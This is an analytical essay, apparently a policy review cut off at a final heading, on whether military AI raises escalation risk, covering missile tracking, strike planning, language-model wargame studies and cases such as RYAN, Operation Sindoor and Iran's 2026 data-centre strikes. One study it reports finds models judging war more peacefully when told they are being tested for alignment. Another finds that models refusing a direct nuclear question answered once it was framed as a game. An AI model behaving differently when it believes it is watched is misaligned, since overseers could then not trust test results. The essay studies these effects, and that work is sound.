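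Small improvements in tracking can make a large difference. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 50 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten survive, and the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million. If the enemy's chance per launcher rises to 95 per cent, only one survives on average, and the chance of losing them all is about 36 per cent. (The figures are invented and treat each launcher as independent, although in practice a single flaw in the tracking could save many launchers at once.) The country then has much more to lose by waiting, and may feel that it must use its missiles early or lose them.

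The tracking can have this effect even if it does not work. Johnson argues that inadvertent escalation depends on whether the other side believes it works. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts also fear that faster detection and decisions could threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces.

Ellsberg analysed a similar problem in 1960, when there were proposals to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles seemed useful for deterrence because they would make the result of a Soviet first strike slightly worse for the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could easily destroy them, so they would be far more useful in an American first strike than in retaliation. Moscow would therefore have more reason to fear an American first strike, and would need less evidence of one before attacking. Software that finds mobile missiles has a similar drawback, because it is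 most useful before the enemy has fired them.

Horowitz also argues that how a state uses AI depends largely on how confident it is that it could retaliate. A government has little reason to take chances with automated warning or launch systems if it is sure its missiles would survive, but more if it fears losing them. If Horowitz is right, the most dangerous uses of AI are likely to appear in states with small or vulnerable arsenals, even if the United States has the best software.

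AI may also make forces easier to hide. Lonergan cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI could help deception more than detection and so leave deterrence intact. Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise expect an intelligent enemy to change its tactics or feed false data to the other side's software. Ukraine already sends hundreds of decoys with its long-range drones, and a missile force could use dummy launchers in the same way. Tracking can also be reassuring, because a government that sees its rival's launchers still in their garages has a reason to lower its estimate of *p*. Johnson suggests that similar image recognition could help verify arms-control agreements.

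Ellsberg's remedy of survivable forces is the main one here too, though better tracking makes such forces harder to build. Johnson also suggests that nuclear powers agree not to attack one another's nuclear command and communications systems. Planners could support such an agreement by setting their software to exclude those sites as targets, along with early-warning radars like the one at Armavir.

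If the exposure argument is right, nuclear states are likely to respond to better tracking by dispersing their missiles earlier in a crisis, keeping more of them on alert or delegating authority to launch. If tracking improves for years and they do none of these things, they have probably found other ways to hide their missiles or never believed the tracking worked.

### Cheapness

Planning a complicated strike used to take a large staff many hours, which gave leaders a practical reason to use force sparingly. IE University's *When AI Goes to War* argues that AI and automation weaken that restraint by making force easier to use and expanding what an army can target. Leaders might then order strikes that would once have taken too much work to plan.

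If AI makes more strikes possible, the total risk of escalation can rise even if each strike is safer. In an invented example, one strike in 1,000 hits something the enemy treats as a major escalation. A campaign of 100 strikes then has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such incident. If better software halves the risk per strike but makes 1,000 strikes possible, the chance rises to about 39 per cent. To keep it at 10 per cent, the software would have to cut the risk per strike to a tenth of its original level.

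The number of strikes could rise further as software takes over more of the work. Foreign Policy predicts that over the next few years armed forces will adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice.

Better information may instead keep a war small. An air force that knows only roughly where a missile workshop is might bomb a whole district, while one that knows the exact building can destroy it with a single weapon. The smaller loss puts less pressure on the other government to retaliate. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe a long shift from mass bombing to smaller forces with guided weapons.

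Precision has this benefit only if the attacker has chosen the right building, which did not happen in Minab. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to respond to efficient targeting by making targets more controversial to attack, for instance by moving a launcher next to a hospital. They think such wars could become longer and less decisive, and a long war has more occasions for escalation, even if each strike is limited.

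A government could also use the savings from AI to scale back its military commitments. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Lonergan and Jensen argue that AI suits an American strategy of restraint, with a smaller military, fewer commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. They make no direct claim about escalation and acknowledge that American military operations seem to be increasing. Cheaper military force makes both restraint and intervention more affordable.

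IE University suggests setting limits on AI-driven target generation. A workable version might cap the number of new targets a headquarters can approve each day at the number its staff can properly check. Commanders who were losing a war would resist such a cap, so it would be easier to agree on in peacetime.

To test the argument that armies strike more when AI makes strikes easier to plan, researchers would need to compare similar campaigns with and without these tools. If armies with the tools struck no more often and attacked the same kinds of target as before, the argument would be wrong. The 13,000 targets struck in Iran are consistent with the argument, but a large air force with a target list built up over decades might have struck nearly as many without AI.

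## What simulated crises show

Many of these arguments concern crises between nuclear powers. Researchers cannot stage these as experiments, so they have simulated them, mostly by having language models play the governments. The results are evidence about language models, but only some of the tools described so far are known to contain one. Maven uses one to answer staff questions and perhaps to draft courses of action. Published descriptions of Ukraine's Model 13 and Model 32 do not mention one.

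### The usual design

In a typical study, a language model receives a description of a country, its aims and the crisis so far, then chooses from a fixed list of actions that runs from peace talks to nuclear war. The simulation program works out the consequences, updates the description and prompts the model to choose again. Each action has a score, so the researchers can measure how far the country escalated.

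Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The team ran each model ten times from each of three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack).

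All five models escalated early, and none had reversed this by the end. Countries built up arms against one another, and sudden jumps in violence followed no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. But one nuclear attack adds as much to the escalation score as 30 peace initiatives subtract, so a few extreme runs can dominate an average.

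The most escalatory model was GPT-4-Base. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes in a policy brief on the study that it was also the only model not trained on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. All five models are now several generations old. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found similar behaviour in 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not remove the problem.

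In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which players advised the American president over two moves. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their answers significantly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to predict what a particular foreign leader will do.

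### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer and more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a fear that the other side was about to strike first.

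On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and it told only the side whose choice had changed.

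The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Opponents backed off after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that gave ground, even when it was losing.

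GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. In scenarios without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won six games. The two sets of scenarios also had different stories, so, as Payne acknowledges, the time limit may not explain the whole change.

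Two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from simulated accidents. In one, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes limited to military targets in the disputed territory, and the program simulated an accident that turned them into total war. The strikes were already so extreme that one error was enough to cause this.

The models' forecasts are closer to what military software does. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's action were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The worst errors came near deadlines, when opponents expected GPT-5.2 to keep holding back as it had for many turns. In one of Payne's examples, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack and GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one. In another, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat and all-out nuclear war followed. That example is weaker evidence of a bad forecast,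 because GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating wargames between models as evidence about human crises, because wargames exist to study how people judge under pressure and these games contain no people. They also find the escalation unsurprising. They argue that models learn from classic books on nuclear strategy, which deal mainly with threats and resolve, and from public statements in which governments exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models seldom learn from the private discussions in which officials express doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

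### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models with standalone questions instead of an unfolding game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country making the decision and added sentences that raised the stakes, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

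In the crisis scenarios, each model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Z.ai's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

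This seems to contradict Payne, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games, while the other study counts answers. If each side had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, the chance that at least one side would use them in a 16-turn game, the average length in Payne's study, would be about 48 per cent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which crises could worsen from turn to turn and one side always won and the other lost.

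The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time, but the models chose each position on the list about equally often, so the order probably explains little of this variation. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

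The models' choices depended more on which country they were deciding for than on the added sentences. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The added sentences, which said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models.

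The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often than the models. Its fixed options also left out some answers. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to one.

### Goals, language and signs of a test

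In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. They expected the AI players to escalate, but the players mostly did not. The players wrote their own moves and set their own aims. They avoided war, apart from some nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

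The two analysts therefore suspect that the goals of the game cause much of the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their game had different goals from Payne's and no menu of actions. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the goals and the menu separately. But goals cannot be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently under the same goals in Payne's games.

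When players write their own moves, a person or an AI must also decide what each move achieves. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested AI referees on 378 moves from a non-military exercise, using the same dice rolls each time. When they judged the moves again, referees that adjusted a rulebook's ruling changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes, while those that ruled freely changed 14 to 16 per cent. A handful of free-form games could therefore end differently because of the referee alone.

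The language and framing of a prompt also affect how models respond. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, scripted nine rounds of a crisis between two fictional nations and had nine models decide the tenth. The model's side could win by launching nuclear weapons, with no risk of retaliation. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to the summary by Jensen and colleagues. When asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A test that asked only the direct question would therefore have made some of them look safer than they were.

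Models may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were, as a country's leader, to start a war. The 32 scenarios varied five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

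That sentence cut the average willingness from about 21 to 7, and every model's score fell. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 when it was included. The ranking changed mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian victims did not clearly increase.

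Chupilkin told the models about the test, so the experiment does not show how often they would recognise one on their own. Doing so could bias the results in either direction. A model may recognise a safety test and act more peacefully than it would in an army headquarters, or recognise a game and play to win because nobody can get hurt.

### Making the models less aggressive

Because the models are sensitive to wording, users can also try to reduce escalation by changing the prompt. Elbaum and Panter repeated the calm-world version of the game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They first lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Separately, they tested three additions to the prompt, each a few dozen words long: a summary of research on escalation, an instruction to think about how to pursue its aims without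 provoking adversaries, and an instruction to think about de-escalation. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Just under 6 | −8% |
| Think about aims and adversaries' reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
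| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The original version produced about six nuclear actions across ten runs and the de-escalation prompt produced none, but every version led to some escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

That is a lot to conclude from one small model and ten runs per version. The experiment does show that escalation in such games is partly under the user's control, and the fixes take almost no effort. However, lowering the temperature mainly makes a model give its most likely answer more often, so a model whose most likely answer is to attack will recommend attacking more reliably. The study did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always advised restraint would score very well, even in a crisis where a government had to defend an ally. Whoever writes the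 prompt can also remove the extra words or ask for bolder options.

### From simulated leaders to planning tools

In most of these studies, a model decides as a national leader, whereas fielded tools forecast, list targets or rank options for a person. The rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is therefore not an estimate of what Maven would recommend. The benchmark is somewhat closer to real use, because in it the model recommends a course of action to someone else.

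Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, may be the closest real tool to those in the simulations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes it as software intended to draft operations plans with language models and test them in automated wargames. Scale AI, which helped create the nuclear benchmark, is also on the team building Thunderforge and so has a commercial interest in this kind of software.

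The inconsistency seen in the benchmark could easily carry over to such a tool. An officer who asks for a recommendation only once cannot tell whether a second attempt would produce the opposite. Running the request five times and showing all the answers would expose the problem, but reading them would take longer.

The officer's request would supply goals and deadlines, since military planning starts from an objective and a crisis usually imposes a time limit. For example, an officer might ask for "options to reopen the strait by Friday." In this respect, the versions of the games that produced the most violence resemble real planning more than the calmer versions do.

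The models' failure to back down would matter most in a tool that writes the list of options itself. Such a tool might give a leader five ways to strike but no option to wait or negotiate. But Gemini chose not to escalate in 58 per cent of its answers to the benchmark's crisis questions, which always listed that option. Requiring every list to include that option might therefore solve much of the problem.

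A forecast could also influence the plan that follows from it. If better strike planning raises the estimated chance of success, a language model that reads the estimate may lean further towards war, since the chance of success affected the models most in Chupilkin's experiment. People also consider their chances, but when one tool relies on another's estimate, an overconfident estimate could appear to have support from both.

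Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three models sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The average score for civilian harm rose as the crises went on. These were ordinary commercial models, tested without the no-strike lists and legal reviews of a real headquarters. Even so, the difference between them suggests that replacing the model inside a planning tool could change the targets the tool proposes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made such a replacement a real possibility.

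### Games with human players

In all of these cases a person still has to accept the advice, and people often defer to software. The best test would be a crisis game in which some experienced players received AI advice and others did not. Very few good games of this kind have been published. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) called for this experiment, with rules simple enough for researchers to repeat the game dozens or hundreds of times. Adding a group that received the same advice from a human expert would separate the effect of AI from the effect of having an adviser.

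CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised game, run in early 2023, that tested whether knowing how much AI a rival has changes people's choices in a crisis. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, handled a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group knew how much AI the rival had and the other did not. In the opening round, there was no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices, and over 60 per cent of players in each group combined different kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military measures.

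CSIS treats this as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the sample is too small to support much confidence. With about 15 players in each group, the game would probably have missed a real difference as large as 30 versus 60 per cent of players choosing a particular response. The players also had no AI advice. In their discussions, however, they raised the concern that the rival's automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack.

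*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior officers faced a version of ChatGPT, which played Russia in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Over five turns, the AI used armed coast guard ships, an export ban and staged media footage, but it stayed below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat.

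Payne's models did the opposite, and the instructions probably explain much of the difference. The organisers had told the AI to treat the risk of escalation as a drawback. Experts on Russia found the AI's behaviour too rational, since the real Kremlin uses nuclear rhetoric and sometimes reacts disproportionately. Officers who practised against such an opponent, or relied on it to predict Moscow's next move, might expect more restraint than Moscow would show.

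The National Security Institute had come closer to testing AI advice in a December 2024 game about Taiwan. Its *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one. On each turn, the AI produced a long list of recommendations covering almost every angle, including evacuation plans and public messaging, while the people picked the few issues they thought most urgent and made large decisions about those. The long list could remind tired officials of something they had missed, but it would also give them much more to read before deciding.

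## What real crises show about escalation

Simulations show how models or players behave in an invented crisis, but only the record of real crises can show whether AI has ever led a government to escalate. An army's use of AI in a war that then grew isn't enough to show that AI caused the escalation, since wars also grew before AI existed.

Evidence that AI escalated a crisis has to tie it to a particular decision. A cabinet might put its missiles on alert because a forecast put the chance of attack at 70 per cent. Fast planning might lead ministers to approve a strike they would have dropped after another day's thought. The enemy might also react to the AI itself, by bombing the computers that run it or firing its missiles early for fear that the software has found them. The best proof would be minutes, message logs and dated orders. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a government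 that explains an attack is usually trying to justify it too.

### How RYAN worked

RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet programme to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike. It combined a computer model of the balance of power with worldwide monitoring for suspicious activity. Although it used no AI in the modern sense, it is the closest historical parallel to an AI system that warns of war.

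The fullest account of the model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House that the US government declassified in 2015. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told the Politburo that it could no longer judge the strategic balance without a computer, and began using the model in 1979. The model held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 staff kept it up to date.

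The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60, but they preferred a score of 70 to leave a margin. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 it had reportedly fallen to 45.

That score measured strength, not the likelihood of an attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it became strong enough, so a fall from 60 to 45 did not show whether anyone in Washington wanted a war. The board suspected that Soviet leaders found the model convincing anyway because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

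Soviet doctrine made a low score more dangerous, because it held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would gain an overwhelming advantage. American simulations similar to the Soviet model suggested that Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed after a surprise attack. The loss from being struck first was so large that even a modest chance of attack could make pre-emption look worthwhile.

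The KGB's worldwide watch for signs of war began in May 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then its head, told a conference of KGB officers that the new American administration was preparing to fight one. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes East German and Soviet files, including a later catalogue of 292 indicators. Officers were to monitor the White House car park, blood banks, the slaughter of cattle and the handling of documents at the US National Archives. Some of the indicators reflected how the Soviet bloc would have prepared for war.

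Many of the 292 signs also appear in peacetime. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week for an innocent reason, independently of the others. Observers would see about three signs a week on average, and only about one week in 20 would pass without any.

The reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. These reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more, in what Gordievsky called a "vicious circle". An officer who noticed lights on late at a ministry might know that staff were finishing a budget, but the report to Moscow would mention only the lights. Software trained on such reports would have exaggerated the threat in the same way.

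Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign that the KGB or its East German partner, the Stasi, had ranked the indicators or decided how many would amount to a warning. They also seem never to have solved the problem of false alarms. In August 1984 a senior KGB officer was still complaining to the Stasi about "the problem of not getting deceived".

### The war scare of 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these missiles would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes.

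Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November KGB stations received an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. There was no such alert, but the telegram implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The advisory board found that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert. It concluded that the United States might have put "our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to get the board's report released, considers the report evidence that the scare was real.

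Several historians disagree, including Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny. Simon Miles gives the fullest counterargument in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives across the former Soviet bloc. He traces most of the evidence for a near-war to Gordievsky's recollections and notes that nobody has found the telegram. Only a month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Miles therefore regards RYAN as a research project at that stage and thinks no one would have trusted it as grounds for a nuclear strike.

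Soviet behaviour that November also fits poorly with a fear of imminent attack. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, which was when a real attack could have begun. The Politburo's next two meetings were mostly about domestic affairs. Earlier, on 26 September, a satellite system had reported incoming American missiles, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning and the General Staff accepted his decision at once.

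Miles is more convincing about Able Archer, because the question is what Soviet leaders believed and Miles's evidence comes from the Soviet side. The board worked from Western files and interviews, and admitted that it did not know how far the model influenced the Politburo. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and no RYAN report from that November has been found. The two accounts of the programme are also hard to reconcile, since the board describes a computer model in regular use from 1979, though the model may have been running while the system of indicators was still under development.

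Soviet leaders could have feared American intentions in general without expecting an attack that week. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, eventually concluded that the Soviets had not been "crying wolf". The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* also finds that their anxiety was genuine.

RYAN is a partial test of the pre-emption argument. The model's score came within five points of its critical level, and the Soviet Union did not strike, but it did prepare to fire faster. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. That limit fell to three hours by October 1980 and to 20 minutes at some point between 1982 and 1985. This fits the argument about exposed forces, but nobody has traced the change to the model. The navy began shortening launch times before the worldwide watch started, and new American missiles gave it reason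 enough to do so.

People who distrusted the warnings were an important safeguard. Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, thought RYAN was a waste of time, and Petrov did not believe the satellite warnings. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match it. The board thought his advice was correct but noted that the officers had acted on instinct, without guidance. A planning tool that recommended matching every enemy alert would have pushed them to raise readiness.

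### India and Pakistan in 2025

India's AI tools for locating Pakistani equipment are the only ones known to have been used in open combat between two nuclear powers. *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (Peri, 2025) describes the fighting but does not discuss AI.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and, on the night of 6 May, attacked nine sites that it called terrorist camps. Pakistan retaliated against military and civilian targets, sending more than 600 drones in one wave. India then struck air defences, command centres and important airfields. The fighting ended on 10 May.

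The conflict escalated from attacks on camps to attacks on airfields in four days, and then stopped. Posen worried about the kind of attacks on air defences and command centres that took place, yet Peri reports that both sides managed the escalation well and that there was less nuclear signalling than in earlier crises.

General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, said there had been room to fight without nuclear war because India has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, aimed its opening strikes at terrorists, and did not try to take territory. He also said that Pakistan had been the first to hit military targets, which left the decision to escalate further with Islamabad. These are one side's explanations after a war it says it won, but they all concern political choices rather than software.

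The crisis shows that two nuclear powers can fight with AI-supported targeting and stop, but not that the AI was safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that such tools raised the chance of nuclear use in a crisis like this from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. That would be a terrible increase, but 95 in 100 such crises would still end without nuclear use. A single good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the tools did not raise the risk.

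The 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan offers a rough comparison. It was much smaller, with an Indian airstrike at Balakot and then close-range dogfights over the Line of Control in Kashmir. AI making force easier to use could explain why the 2025 fighting was more intense, but India had also acquired long-range missiles, drones and better air defences since 2019. General Chauhan's explanation points to those weapons. In August 2025 he said that governments had become more inclined to use force because "political objectives today can be achieved by short duration conflicts", and that precise strikes made war less costly. He too was arguing that force had become easier to use, but he credited precision rather than AI.

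Pakistan's records might be more revealing than India's. They could show whether commanders moved missile units or changed their readiness because they thought Indian software had found them. That would be a reaction to AI in the strict sense, but no such record is public.

### Iran and the data centres

Iran retaliated across the Gulf for the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026, and its targets soon included commercial data centres. Amazon said that by 2 March drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another had damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby (Associated Press in Fortune, 2026). The damage interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps.

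This is the strongest candidate for a case of escalation in reaction to military AI. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that the US military uses Amazon's cloud for some of its work, including running Claude for some intelligence functions, but that doesn't show that any of it took place in the Gulf. Iran's stated reasons also changed from one attack or threat to the next.

| When in 2026 | Attack or threat | Iran's stated reason | AI named? |
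|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain | To identify the centres' role in supporting enemy forces | No |
| March | List of American technology firms as targets | A strike on an Iranian bank, and military use of the firms' technology | Not in the reported wording |
| 31 March | Threat to 18 companies | Assassinations of Iranians | Yes |
| 1–2 April | Amazon in Bahrain and, by Iran's account, Oracle in Dubai | The killing of Iranians | No |
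| Later in the war | Amazon in Bahrain again, by Iran's account | US strikes on an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin | No |

The first reason, which came from the Fars news agency, is odd because bombing a building is a poor way to learn what it does. The March list followed a strike on a bank that reportedly killed several employees. Futurism, citing Al Jazeera, reports that Iranian media said the war was becoming an "infrastructure war", which widened the range of legitimate targets. Politis' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards List Major US Tech Firms as ‘Legitimate Targets’* adds that the list cited the military uses of the companies' technology.

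Only the statement of 31 March mentioned AI. The Revolutionary Guards called American information technology and AI companies "the main element in designing and tracking terror targets", Quartz reports. They told the companies' staff in the region to leave their workplaces at once, according to Engadget's *Iran threatens imminent attacks on US tech companies in the Middle East*. They threatened to attack a facility belonging to one of the companies for every further assassination.

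The full list of companies the IRGC threatened, in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, only loosely fits a campaign against military AI. It includes Palantir, Google and Nvidia, but also the bank JP Morgan, Boeing and Tesla. It omits Anthropic, whose model was reportedly used in Maven, and Amazon, although Iran attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain a day or two later.

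The evidence for that attack is good. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the site. For the strike on Oracle, bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) cites only the Guards' own statement about "disabling the terror machine". Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guards presented the Bahrain attack as their first action against "espionage" firms. If so, either they were not counting the strikes on Amazon a month earlier, or they had since found a new justification for attacking it. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reports that Amazon's public status page did not confirm the last claimed attack.

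In its 31 March statement, Iran complained that its enemies were killing its leaders and described AI as the means. Without Maven, the United States and Israel would still have killed Iranian commanders, as Israel had done for years with older methods, and Iran would still have retaliated. But AI may have affected what Iran attacked, because companies that help to find targets are easier to present as military objectives than banks, and data centres are large, fixed and hard to defend. At most, AI was one reason the war spread to new kinds of target.

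It is also unclear whether Iran's surviving leaders or a junior commander ordered the first strikes. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes this as largely irrelevant to the strategic questions. It matters a great deal for tracing the cause, because a local officer may have chosen a large, undefended building within range, and headquarters may have supplied the reason afterwards.

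IE University argues more broadly that armies' reliance on commercial technology exposes data centres, satellites and undersea cables to attack. Iran reportedly used Chinese commercial satellite services for its strikes on American bases. On this view, the danger comes from civilian companies doing any kind of military work, and would remain even if none of it involved AI.

### Fast bombing and a war without a victory

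In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Noema, August 2026), the long-time American defence analyst John Arquilla argues that AI failed in Iran in a different way. He writes that air forces have always hoped to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland and have seldom managed it. American bombing flattened North Korean cities, but the Korean War ended in a draw. More bombs fell on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany, and the United States still lost. Serbia did withdraw from Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of bombing, but the bombs did negligible damage to its hidden ground forces. AI was supposed to change this by making bombing faster and more precise, but Arquilla thinks Iran shows that it did not.

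Arquilla would rather use AI to support troops and ships in battle, as Ukraine does with its drones. *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026) made much the same case in April, before the outcome was known.

Other critics give explanations for the result that do not depend on the use of AI. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), an opinion article from July, argues that the United States had a detailed plan for destroying things but no serious one for coping with Iranian disruption. It judges the deal then under negotiation a draw at best. An analyst cited in Small Wars Journal (2026) blames shifting political aims and military and diplomatic efforts that never worked towards a common end.

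Arquilla's argument is therefore good evidence that better targeting did not make up for poor strategy, but it bears on escalation only indirectly. A government that has hit thousands of targets without getting what it wants may be tempted to hit more, and President Trump threatened several times to resume the bombing. But no published record connects those threats to software recommendations.

### Russia and the deep strikes

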